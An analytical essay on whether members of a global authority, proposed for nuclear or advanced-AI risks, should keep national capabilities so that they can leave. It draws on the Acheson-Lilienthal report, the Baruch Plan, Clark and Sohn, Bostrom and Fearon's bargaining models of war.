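# Retained National Capability and the Right to Leave a Global Authority

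## What exit, retained capability and monopoly mean

A global authority is a body above states with the power to enforce rules on its members. People have been designing such bodies since 1945, first to prevent nuclear war and lately to prevent disasters from advanced AI. The designers of any such body have to decide whether members may leave and which weapons or other dangerous capabilities they keep while they stay, and the two decisions are connected.

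Suppose a state joins a global authority whose charter lets any member withdraw on a year's notice. It disbands its army and scraps its missiles but keeps its police. Twenty years later its parliament votes to leave, and the state gives proper notice. The authority's council says the moment is too dangerous, refuses the notice and sends troops to the state's ports. The state has the stronger legal case under the charter but can't enforce it, because the council commands the only army.

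One response is to let members keep some capability in reserve, such as an army, a nuclear programme or a stock of AI chips. The opposing response is that an authority set up to prevent a catastrophe can do so only if it alone holds the means of causing one. Whether a stable arrangement exists between these positions depends a good deal on how one defines exit, retained capability and monopoly.

### The right to leave and the ability to leave

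Exit is a member's withdrawal from a union, a treaty or an authority. The right to exit is a legal fact that can be looked up, while the ability to exit is closer to a prediction about whether the member could complete its withdrawal if the authority tried to stop it.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sets out the rules on leaving a treaty in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work. A party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty does not mention leaving, a party may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, it removes an essential basis of the party's consent, and it radically transforms what the party still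 has to do. The UN Charter has no termination clause. If the treaty founding a global authority did not mention leaving, its members would probably have no legal right to leave.

None of this settles what happens when the authority ignores the law. James Yunker, an economist who has designed a limited world federation, argues in *New Thinking on an Old Dream* (2015) that a right of withdrawal would be "essentially meaningless" if nations had no armed forces to back their decision. That overstates the point a little. Britain left the European Union without relying on its armed forces, and a member's ability to leave also depends on its wealth, its allies and how much the others would sacrifice to keep it. But a member with none of these to back its right depends on the authority's goodwill, and it may be leaving precisely because it has lost that goodwill.

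The ability to leave can also exist without the right. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has nuclear weapons, although Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. In 1869, four years after the Union defeated the eleven states that had declared secession, the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not leave unilaterally, but allowed that it might leave through revolution or with the consent of the other states. Consent would have given a state the right to leave, whereas revolution requires only the ability.

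The wording of an exit clause can affect a member's ability to leave. Most exit clauses require notice so that the remaining members have time to adjust. But this means a member that expects resistance has to announce its plan and then wait while the authority prepares to resist.

Older theory ties exit to arms quite directly. In a confederation, according to Oughton, in *Summary of Glossop's World Federation*, members keep complete control of their armed forces and can withdraw at any time; in a federation they transfer some powers to the centre and commit themselves to staying. Designers of global authorities have been less tidy. Pavković (2015), in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation*, sorts their answers to a departing member into four:

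- Yunker would let it go, with its weapons.
- The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a Global Safety Authority that could use lethal force to destroy the nuclear weapons of states that refuse to submit. Pavković infers that it could use the same force to stop a weak state from seceding.
- The writer Jonathan Schell, who proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by agreement, would have the other states rearm, so that the leaver gains no advantage.
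- Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, would have a world state treat secession as a crime and suppress it.

Pavković finds a problem with each approach. Yunker's permission leaves the arsenals in place, so the danger remains. Force might set off the nuclear exchange that the authority exists to prevent. Rearmament may not deter a state that already faces conquest by conventional armies, and a criminal law will not stop a group that believes it is defending itself. Etzioni's plan relies on coercion, but on pragmatic grounds he would not use force to disarm Russia or the United States, which are too well armed to coerce.

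### From forces in being to skills alone

Retained capability is whatever means of force or production a member keeps under its own control after joining. It comes in degrees, and a useful way to rank them is by how long the member would need between deciding to fight and having a weapon ready.

Take tanks. A state with forces in being has a tank brigade at its base, with crews, fuel and shells, and can move it tonight. A state with stored arms has the same tanks greased and parked in a locked shed, and needs perhaps some weeks to assemble crews and get the engines running. Below that comes latent production: no tanks at all, but a tractor factory with the presses and welding shops to build them, given a year or so. At the bottom are skills alone. The factory has closed, and its engineers teach at the technical college. (The times are rough, and would differ a great deal for a warhead or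 an AI system.)

Latency, the usual term for the lower part of this scale, is a state's ability to build a weapon or system it does not now have, using skills, materials and plants already in place. Breakout time is how long the state would need to go from latency to a usable weapon or system. Reconstitution is rebuilding a capability that a state gave up under an agreement.

Custody matters as well as distance. *Freedom From War* (1961), the US State Department's programme for general disarmament, proposed that states first move surplus arms into depots supervised by an International Disarmament Organization, and later destroy them or convert them to peaceful uses. Tanks in a depot under foreign guard are less useful to a departing member than tanks it controls itself, and may be useless if the guards can call on the authority's army.

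Proposals differ in how far down the scale they go. Yunker stays at the top, letting members keep whatever forces they think necessary, including nuclear weapons. The State Department wanted to disband national forces beyond those needed for internal order, forbid states to re-establish them and prohibit most arms manufacture. Those measures cover every level of the scale except know-how. Schell deliberately stopped at latent production. States would abolish their nuclear weapons but keep an inspected capacity to build and deliver them within an agreed short time. The draft AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would go lower still, since it restricts research as well as chips and training. Even so, researchers would keep what they had learned if inspectors removed their chips or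 closed their laboratory.

A member further down the scale alarms the others less, but its capability also gives it less protection against an authority that moves quickly. A factory that needs a year to produce tanks cannot stop troops who arrive within a week. It may still help deter an authority that considers the years after the invasion, when it would have to control a country that knows how to arm itself.

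### What a monopoly can cover

A monopoly is the authority's sole possession of some capability. The word has covered at least three quite different demands.

The widest form of monopoly covers all arms. Giuseppe Borgese, secretary of a Chicago committee that drafted a world constitution after the Second World War, claimed "the monopoly of weapons" for the world republic in a 1953 book that Yunker quotes, along with the forces needed to repress "insurrection and separation". The committee's own text was looser. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) has national governments "surrender their arms" to a republic that is "indivisible and one", but lets states and communities keep domestic militias. The republic's Chamber of Guardians caps the size and technology of each militia, and the republic reserves to itself all forces and arms manufacture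 above those caps.

A monopoly of heavy arms is the more common demand. World federalists who met at Montreux in 1947 wanted nations to disarm down to their "internal policing requirements". The State Department in 1961 would have left states with non-nuclear forces for internal order, alongside a United Nations Peace Force. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, wanted complete disarmament and thought that leaving states even a tenth of their 1960 armaments would be too much. Their plan was otherwise modest, which shows that an authority can claim nearly all the weapons while having few powers. Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, calls it minimalist, in contrast to the maximalist Chicago draft, because Clark and Sohn wanted to abolish war without creating a government for all of humanity's problems.

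The narrowest demand covers one dangerous technology. The Montreux delegates listed the ownership and control of atomic development separately from general disarmament, and one can want the first without the second. The AI treaty of Scher and colleagues is similarly narrow, though strictly it sets up a prohibition rather than a monopoly, since the coalition enforcing it would also be barred from building superintelligence. The difference matters considerably to a member that wants to leave, because under a monopoly it would face an authority that holds the weapon it gave up.

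Having armed forces also differs from having the right to use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes Wendt's world state as having a global monopoly on the *legitimate use* of force. Such a state could leave national armies in place, and Pavković notes that Wendt allows for them as subcontractors. A member would then lose the right to fight on its own account but keep much of its ability to do so.

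Narrowing the scope changes the dispute because it affects the two sides' arguments differently. Clark and Sohn, as Yunker quotes them, gave two reasons for complete disarmament. The first was that no practicable world police force could deal with aggression or revolt if states kept substantial armaments. This reason weakens as members' weapons get lighter. The second was that merely reducing weapons of mass destruction could not remove fear. This reason applies fully to a single technology, because a small remainder may be enough for disaster. A member that gives up only that technology still has an army to resist occupation, so the dispute is then about whether the army would be enough and how anyone could be sure that the member had given up the technology.

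### The trap and the defector

People who want members to stay armed fear being unable to leave a global authority that becomes tyrannical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Kant the objection that a world government would sink into global tyranny. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the worst case is a tyranny "from which there may be no escape". People can flee a national tyranny across a border, and a conquered people can hope for help from a rival power, but a universal authority would have no such border and no rival. Elections and courts might restrain it, and Koenig-Archibugi's *The controversial case for a world government* argues that such a government need not bring tyranny at all. But the fear is that the restraints will fail when the member has already handed over its weapons. The council need not be malicious for this to happen,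 since one honestly convinced that a single departure endangers everybody would behave much as the council did in the example above.

People who want a monopoly fear that a single member could defeat the authority's purpose. If one state with a certain weapon could do irreparable harm, a member that keeps the weapon can ignore the rules, and others who see this will want the weapon too. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to AI development has to cover all countries, because if only the cautious stop, the rest will carry on. They concede that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarian control, but think the present course creates more. Yunker's federation would be open to defiance by its strongest members. Its own force would be about the size of France's or Britain's, while members could keep arsenals of any size, so the United States or Russia would be far stronger than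 the government above them. A member with a few hundred warheads would be dangerous even if it acted from a real grievance rather than malice.

Two thresholds determine whether a member can keep enough capability to leave the authority without keeping enough to cause a catastrophe. The exit threshold is the least retained capability at which the centre would lose more than it gained by coercing a departing member. The catastrophe threshold is the level at which one member alone could cause the disaster that the authority exists to prevent. If the exit threshold is lower, a member could keep enough to leave but too little to cause the disaster. If it is higher, any member strong enough to leave could also cause the disaster, so the designers have to accept either members too weak to leave or members able to cause it. A stronger authority raises the exit threshold, and new technology can lower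 the catastrophe threshold.

### Where the evidence comes from

No authority of this kind exists. According to the Wilson Center, neither the Truman nor the Eisenhower administration accepted proposals to give the United Nations nuclear weapons, in Truman's case partly because they threatened America's atomic monopoly. The latest call for a body to oversee AI is much more modest: in September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Their statement is not binding and creates no agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. Evidence on exit therefore has to come from elsewhere, and each source has limitations.

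Federations are the closest thing to a direct test. In some, such as Yugoslavia in 1991, a central army has faced members that wanted to leave and had their own weapons. These cases can show whether such weapons deter the centre, provoke it or only lengthen the war. But a federation has neighbours, which may arm the departing member, recognize it or threaten to intervene. A universal authority would have no neighbours, so only its own members could do these things. Also, the weapons in these conflicts could ruin a country but not endanger the world, so federations are better evidence about the trap than about the catastrophe.

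Arms-control treaties are nearly the reverse case. States have given up or limited catastrophic weapons under inspection, and Ukraine surrendered the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for written assurances. These cases can show how well inspection works and how far a disarmed state can rely on promises, but the treaties have no central body with an army. Finke assumes that the great powers in an AI agreement would feel only minor material constraints and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. There is thus little doubt that a great power could leave a treaty, while its ability to leave a global authority is the main uncertainty.

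Formal models start from assumptions about who is stronger, what each side knows and what each side would lose by fighting, and derive what rational parties would do. They are good at exposing commitment problems, in which nobody believes a promise because its maker will later have both the power and a reason to break it. They cannot show how often the assumptions hold or how much military force is enough.

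Draft treaties and constitutions show what people found they had to include when they tried to write the rules down. In the draft by Hutchins and colleagues, the Chamber of Guardians alone controls the world republic's armed forces. If sedition breaks out in a Guardian's home region, or a majority of the chamber thinks it is imminent, that Guardian loses the seat unless the other Guardians unanimously decide otherwise. The drafters evidently expected that some region would one day try to break away, and they denied it a say over the army sent to stop it. Nobody has lived under such a clause, so we can't tell from the text whether it would prevent a revolt or start one.

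## Why a global authority might need a monopoly, and the tyranny objection

The first detailed plan for an international monopoly was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. They started from the usual idea of the time, that nations would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. By March the five had unanimously rejected that idea. They proposed instead an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry.

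### Why inspecting national plants would not do

Producing electricity from uranium involves much of the same work as making bombs, so an inspector in a national plant has to find out what the owners intend. Barnard and his fellow consultants cited an estimate that it would take 300 inspectors to guard against diversion at a single diffusion plant, which separates out the kind of uranium that bombs need. The inspectors would have to check individuals as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would, and they doubted that able people would want to be inspectors.

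Inspectors would also tend to fall behind. They can't look for a factory that works on a principle they don't know, and a government that has found a new method has good reason to hide it. The consultants concluded that a controlling body had to do its own research so that it knew as much as the people it was watching.

They gave most weight to rivalry. If Country A may lawfully run a plant that it could turn over to bombs, Country B has to wonder whether it will. B then has a reason to start a secret programme as insurance, and A has the same reason because it can foresee this. The inspectors then face governments that are trying to deceive them, and every visit publicly casts doubt on some nation's honesty.

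The consultants solved this problem by changing what counted as a violation. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends to do with the ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says it is "not the motive but the operation which is illegal". An operation is much easier to see than a motive, so the monopoly was mainly a way to make cheating visible, and it did not require the authority to be strong.

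Later experience only partly supports the consultants. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, regulates and inspects the industry but does not own it. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons. But most countries with reactors have not built weapons, and satellites and air sampling now reveal much that inspectors in 1946 would have missed. Inspection of national plants has worked better than the consultants predicted, but not well enough for a technology where a single failure would be fatal.

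### What the authority would own

The authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines and refineries, hold the stockpiles, and build and operate the large reactors and separation plants. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, partly so that it would learn of new dangers first.

The consultants wanted to leave nations as much of the rest as they safely could. Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, nations and their citizens could do any research except on explosives, and could run the safer kinds of reactor under licence. The authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. It would also keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous activities. This would give it considerable power, since after a new discovery it could take a whole industry out of national hands. The consultants recognized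 that nations might want to approve some of these decisions themselves, and left the question to whoever wrote the charter.

The scheme depended on uranium being indispensable and scarce. By the 1950s, according to Summerscales, uranium ore had proved more abundant than previously believed, and controlling the mines was no longer workable. Such a monopoly needs an input that the authority can control, and the authority can lose that control even if no member cheats.

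### The strategic balance

The Atomic Development Authority would have been a weak monopolist. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* did not expect it to be able to defend its plants against the country in which they stood, and said that a United Nations guard might be desirable but would be "little more than a token". To protect the plants and stockpiles, the report called for the charter to spread them among nations in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain much by seizing the ones on its own soil.

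If the authority had separation plants in the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and Soviet troops seized the Soviet ones, everyone would know. The consultants estimated that the Soviet government would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. In that time, the American and British governments could take over the plants on their own soil and start making bombs too. The authority would lengthen the delay by keeping its stockpiles small and choosing plant designs that were hard to convert.

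The balance was a safeguard in case the plan collapsed. Barnard and colleagues required, among other things, that a nation such as the United States still be relatively secure compared with any other if the plan failed. The same concern shaped the transition. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* pointed out that some of the dangerous plants would stay on American soil throughout, so a breakdown would leave the United States well placed to make atomic weapons.

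The authority's monopoly was unusual because it formally held everything, yet each host country kept its ordinary army and a latent capability with a breakout time of about a year. A host could therefore leave, and the authority had no means of stopping it. The deterrent was how the other hosts would respond. The plan is the earliest serious attempt to combine sole central ownership with some means for members to protect themselves, and modern proposals for joint ownership of dangerous technology draw on this idea.

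This arrangement had weaknesses as a protection for members. A country without a plant had nothing to seize, and the consultants promised security only to "the major powers". Running plants in more countries would also teach more engineers how to run them. The protection was a race to rearm, which is safe only if the countries start level and those falling behind don't attack before the others have rearmed.

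### Baruch's penalties and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the authority's ownership of dangerous activities and the dispersal of its plants, but changed what would happen to a violator.

The consultants had relied on a warning signal, after which other nations could act "alone or in concert". Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance, as immediate and certain as possible. His list of offences covered illegally possessing a bomb or material for one, operating a dangerous project without a licence, seizing the authority's plants, and wilfully interfering with its work. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto punishment, so he proposed that no veto should protect a nation that broke its promise not to develop or use atomic energy for destructive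 purposes. His reason was that a nation that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

This was a large change for a member that wanted to leave. Under the consultants' version, a host that took back its plants would alarm other states and might start an arms race. Under Baruch's, it would commit an international crime, and even a great power could not block the penalty. But Baruch did not propose an army for the authority, so other states would have had to impose it. Punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a major war, whatever the voting rule.

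Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to Summerscales, its leaders disliked Western inspectors, believed that the United States had an unfair advantage in the Security Council, and would have had to accept controls before the Americans destroyed any bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed disarmament first and controls afterwards.

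The Baruch Plan might have failed even without the veto clause. The Soviets had shown cautious interest in the consultants' version, but Soviet documents described in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think any agreement was possible, or even desirable. The Soviet Union was also already working on its own bomb. The strategic balance probably would not have been enough to persuade it to join, because a promise of equal plants some years later was worth little to a country facing an American monopoly in the meantime.

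### Later plans with a stronger centre

Later plans went well beyond atomic energy and gave the central authority an army. Clark and Sohn's *World Peace Through World Law*, first published in 1958, set a ten-year schedule for complete disarmament. At the end of it, members would have kept only police, and a World Peace Force would, as Baratta describes the plan, have been the only force equipped with arms. The plan would also have abolished the Security Council, and with it the veto.

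Clark and Sohn worried about who might capture such a force. Under their plan, no state could supply more than 3 per cent of its personnel. The force could have no bases in the twelve most populous states, and citizens of those states could not serve in its top command, so that no great power could take it over. The 1946 consultants took almost the opposite approach, placing the dangerous plants inside the great powers so that these could balance one another. Clark and Sohn's arrangement protects members from one another fairly well, but members' only protection from the force itself is the world assembly that controls it, which the world's people would elect.

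The plan was a set of amendments to the UN Charter, which has no provision on leaving. A right to leave would have fitted badly with the rest of the plan anyway, because a state that left could rearm while its neighbours had only police forces.

The State Department's *Freedom From War* is blunter about the balance of force. In its third and last stage, disarmament would proceed until "no state would have the military power to challenge" a progressively strengthened UN Peace Force. States would keep forces for internal order and supply manpower to the Peace Force. The programme has no withdrawal clause. It was an outline for negotiators, so one might have been added later, but a state that used it in the third stage would have faced a Peace Force that, by design, it could not resist.

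Nearly all of the programme's protections for members apply before the final stage. The first stage would cap American and Soviet forces at 2.1 million men each, and no stage could begin until inspectors had verified the one before. The programme accepts that nations are unlikely to give up their means of self-protection without an alternative. It offers the Peace Force as that alternative, but does not explain what a member should do if the Peace Force became the threat.

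Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) propose a softer version of the idea in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*. Building on Clark and Sohn, they call for a standing International Peace Force of 600,000 to 1,200,000 professionals. They estimate that a force of 800,000 would cost about $21 a year for each person on the planet, compared with $234 for current military spending. Countries could keep the forces they need to maintain order. Much of the saving comes from countries giving up the rest of their armies, which would also make it hard for them to leave.

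### The arithmetic of many holders

Behind all these plans is a simple thought about numbers. Suppose each holder of a weapon has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in any one year. It gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If the holders are independent of one another, n of them all get through T years with probability (1 − p)^(nT), so the risk of at least one catastrophe is

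1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

If p = 0.001, or one chance in a thousand each year, and T = 50 years, the risk is about 5% with one holder and about 63% with twenty. This value of p is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure. But on these assumptions, a world with many holders can be quite dangerous even if each is very careful.

The assumptions matter a good deal, as the following figures show.

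| Assumption | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|
| One holder, p = 0.001 | 5% |
| Twenty independent holders, p = 0.001 | 63% |
| Twenty holders, with rivalry doubling p to 0.002 | 86% |
| Twenty holders, with deterrence halving p to 0.0005 | 39% |
| Nineteen careful holders (p = 0.0001) and one reckless one (p = 0.01) | 45% |
| The nineteen careful holders alone | 9% |
| One holder, p = 0.01 | 39% |
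| One holder, p = 0.02 | 64% |

Independence can fail in two ways. First, holders may share a cause of failure, such as a flaw in a warning system they all use. If p stays the same for each holder, this lowers the chance that at least one will fail, because the failures tend to happen together. If twenty holders always failed together, the risk would be 5% again, although the disaster might be much larger. Second, holders affect one another's p. A false alarm in one country can frighten another into firing, which raises p, while the fear of retaliation makes each more cautious, which lowers it. Which effect is larger is a long-standing dispute about nuclear deterrence that the formula can't resolve.

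Differences in p between holders may matter more. In the example with one reckless holder, disarming that holder cuts the risk from 45% to 9%, whereas disarming ten of the careful ones cuts it only to 42%. This seems to favour disarming only the worst holder, but nobody can reliably identify that holder fifty years ahead, and a reckless government is probably the least willing to disarm.

The last two rows bear on tyranny. The case for monopoly assumes that the authority would be about as safe as an ordinary holder, but it could be less safe and still reduce the risk of catastrophe. Twenty holders at p = 0.001 are together as dangerous as a single holder at about 0.02, so the world would still be safer with an authority ten times as reckless as the typical member it disarmed. If the authority were much more than twenty times as reckless, the monopoly would increase the risk. The formula also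 leaves out tyranny itself, which can happen without an explosion and so is not counted in p.

### When the holders are individuals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends this reasoning from governments to everyone in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. His best-known example is "easy nukes", nuclear weapons that anyone could make at home from ordinary materials. Real nuclear weapons need rare materials and large industrial plants. Bostrom argues that if they had been easy to make, civilization would probably not have survived their discovery, because among billions of people a few would want to use them.

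The formula gives a 63% risk that someone uses the weapon in the first year if a million people can build it and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any given year. Deterrence and careful statecraft would not help much.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, states have no reliable way to solve their common problems, and people's motives vary widely. He considers two main remedies. One is preventive policing thorough enough to catch almost anyone who starts a forbidden project, perhaps through constant surveillance of everyone. The other is effective global governance, which would stop states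 from endangering one another and could force a careless state to police its own people.

This argument for monopoly is weaker than it first appears, because it depends on the urn containing a black ball, and nobody knows whether it does. It also calls for control over who uses a technology, which doesn't require one body to own it. National police forces could do most of the monitoring if every state did it properly. But if easy nukes did exist, the catastrophe threshold would be so low that hardly any retained capability of that kind would be safe, and the authority would have to monitor what people do in their own kitchens. Bostrom acknowledges that the same powers could serve a despot.

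### A monopolist with no outside check

Immanuel Kant, writing before such weapons existed, wanted to end war but rejected a single world power. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that separate states, even with the danger of war between them, were better than a universal monarchy. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a league of free states. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he described a congress of states that its members could dissolve at any time, and contrasted it with the American union, whose members could not dissolve it. He also wanted standing armies to disappear eventually, but did not object to citizens training in arms to defend their country. Kant's league therefore gave states a way to leave and some means of protecting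 that option, both of which later monopoly plans removed.

His argument about distance looks dated, since a government can now watch and command people on the other side of the world. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this makes the danger worse. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and relaxed it, in part because they could see freer countries doing better. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer countries to see. Better surveillance would help it find dissenters, and longer lifespans could delay the succession crises that gave reformers their chance.

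Caplan estimates a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He says these are guesses. Spread evenly over a thousand years, 25% is about 0.03% a year, less than the one in a thousand used above for a single ordinary holder of the weapon. On those numbers a monopoly still looks safer. But Caplan counts only tyrannies that last a millennium, and he suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Someone who shares that view could accept all these figures and still oppose the monopoly.

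In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nobody restrains their neighbours, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains their rulers. How much anarchy they can live with depends on how easily others can reach and destroy them. Nuclear weapons have brought the whole planet within range, so in his view separate sovereign states can no longer keep their people safe. He wants states to bind one another by mutual restraints, including arms control, rather than create a world sovereign, so that neither a rival nor a centre can act alone. He also points out that nuclear weapons concentrate power inside the states that have them, because one leader may have to decide within minutes whether to use them. This counts against the idea that a national arsenal safeguards liberty, since it might protect a country from a tyrannical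 global authority and still leave citizens with very little control over their own ruler.

Alexander Wendt answers the tyranny objection in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) by arguing that a tyrannical world state would not last. People and states, he argues, struggle for recognition until others treat them as equals. As weapons become more destructive, the strong find it harder to ignore these demands. The struggle ends only when a common authority with a monopoly on legitimate force recognizes everyone, which he guessed might take one or two centuries. An empire that conquered the world would not recognize its subjects as equals, so they would keep resisting until it changed or broke up.

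Kant would have agreed that a world tyranny would break up, so much of the dispute with Caplan is over whether one could be stable. Wendt's mechanism requires people who are able to resist, and Caplan's surveillance state is designed to find them before they do. If it worked well, the struggle for recognition could go on for a very long time without result. Even if the tyranny fell after eighty years, that would do little for a member that had asked to leave in the first year. Wendt's prediction is more believable if the world state leaves national armies in place, as he allows, because a government that refuses to recognize a member then has to contend with that member's soldiers.

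## How retained capability changes the bargain over leaving

A member's soldiers protect it only if the authority would lose more by fighting them than it could expect to gain. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this comparison.

### The centre's calculation

Suppose a member gives notice, and the centre (the authority's council and the forces it commands) has to decide whether to stop it. Let k be the capability that the member has kept, V the value to the centre of keeping the member, p(k) the chance that force would succeed, and C(k) the cost of using it. More capability lowers p and raises C. A centre that cares only about its expected gain will coerce the member if

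p(k)·V > C(k).

With V set at 100, three members might look like this:

| What the member kept | Chance of success, p | Cost, C | Centre's expected gain from force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arms | 0.95 | 10 | +85 |
| Some arms | 0.60 | 50 | +10 |
| More arms | 0.40 | 60 | −20 |

The centre would coerce the first two members and let the third go. The exit threshold is the level of k at which the expected gain falls to zero. If p and C change linearly between "some arms" and "more arms", the threshold is a third of the way from the first to the second. A member just below the threshold has paid for an army but would still be attacked if it tried to leave, and the war would be much bloodier than if it had no army.

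The threshold also depends on V, which is higher if one departure would tempt others. At V = 150 the centre would break even by attacking the member with more arms, and at V = 200 it would gain 20. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, notes that states sometimes fight damaging wars so that others won't think them easy to coerce, and that small groups such as the Chechens may fight losing wars to show that they are hard to subdue. At V = 80, where the member matters less to the centre, even "some arms" would be enough for it to leave.

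### Why the two sides might not settle

The table leaves out negotiation. Fearon argues that because war destroys lives and resources, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. An explanation of a war between rational governments therefore has to show what kept them from reaching such a settlement.

Suppose that leaving is worth 100 to the member with some arms, and that a war would cost it 40. With a 40% chance of winning, its expected gain from a war is zero, while the centre's is 10. Both would be better off if the member left peacefully and paid the centre between 10 and 100, perhaps by taking on a share of the authority's debts. Arms therefore affect the price of leaving as well as whether a member can leave at all. The unarmed member would have to offer at least 85, while the one with more arms could leave without paying.

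Such deals are hard to reach partly because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. In 1904, as Fearon describes, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well the Japanese army would fight. They could not prove the army's strength without revealing how they planned to win, and Russia, thinking Japan would not dare attack, refused to compromise. A departing member might have the same difficulty. Its reserves deter the centre only if the centre believes they would turn up and fight, but explaining how they would hold the mountain passes would help the centre capture those passes.

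The other main obstacle is a commitment problem, which can lead to war even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

### Acting before the member is ready

Suppose the member with some arms will have more in two years. If the centre uses force now, it expects a net gain. If it waits, it will lose more than it gains by using force, and the member will be able to leave whenever it likes. The centre therefore has a reason to disarm the member now, even if the member has not asked to leave and never will. In May 1990, a year before Slovenia and Croatia declared independence, the Yugoslav army ordered its forces to take control of the republics' territorial defence weapons, which looks much like this kind of preventive disarmament.

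The member could try to buy the centre off. But there is a limit to what it can hand over at once, and a promise to pay the rest later is worth little, because the centre could not collect once the member was stronger. In Fearon's model, one side's chance of winning a war is about to rise from p₁ to p₂ and stay there. The declining side prefers to attack first if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where c is its cost of war and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. The more patient it is, the smaller the shift in power that will make it attack.

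That may be too small, because Fearon treats c as a single payment, which becomes trivial beside an endless stream of future benefits. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. A very patient declining side then attacks if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning. In the table, the member's chance of winning rises by 20 percentage points, so a patient centre would fight to prevent the rise only if war would destroy less than about a sixth of what was at stake. If war would destroy more, avoiding it would save enough for the member to buy peace with payments the centre could rely on. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides save by not fighting.

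The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If a member adds a battalion a year, it and the authority can adjust their terms each year. A programme that gives no protection until its last month and a great deal afterwards is far more dangerous. This helps explain why Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a weapon. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the same logic to a state approaching superintelligence.

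According to Fearon, a declining power fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The centre could have this fear even if it doesn't think the member is planning an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would get its way in the Balkans. Fearon doubts that this worry alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war. A council worried about its future authority would probably also look for a convenient crisis rather than attack without one.

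Powell describes a different motive for using force, which is the expense of guarding against an armed neighbour for ever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to keep up its deterrent indefinitely, the cost might oblige it to consider starting a war at the best moment. Suppose that guarding against the member with more arms costs the centre 3 a year, and that the centre values each year at 95% of the one before. All that spending is worth 60 today, so disarming the member would be worth 160 instead of 100. The expected gain from force would rise from −20 to +4, and the centre would have a reason to attack the member because of the arms that had protected it.

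The member can also be the side losing strength. Under a ten-year disarmament schedule like Clark and Sohn's, a member that expected to drop below its exit threshold in year six would have a reason to leave in year five. But it might never find a good time to leave. Powell discusses another of Fearon's results, on states bargaining over territory that confers military power. If each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, the stronger side demands each time the most that the weaker side will give up without a war, so the weaker side never fights. Gradual disarmament could likewise leave a member unable to resist without ever giving it enough reason to fight.

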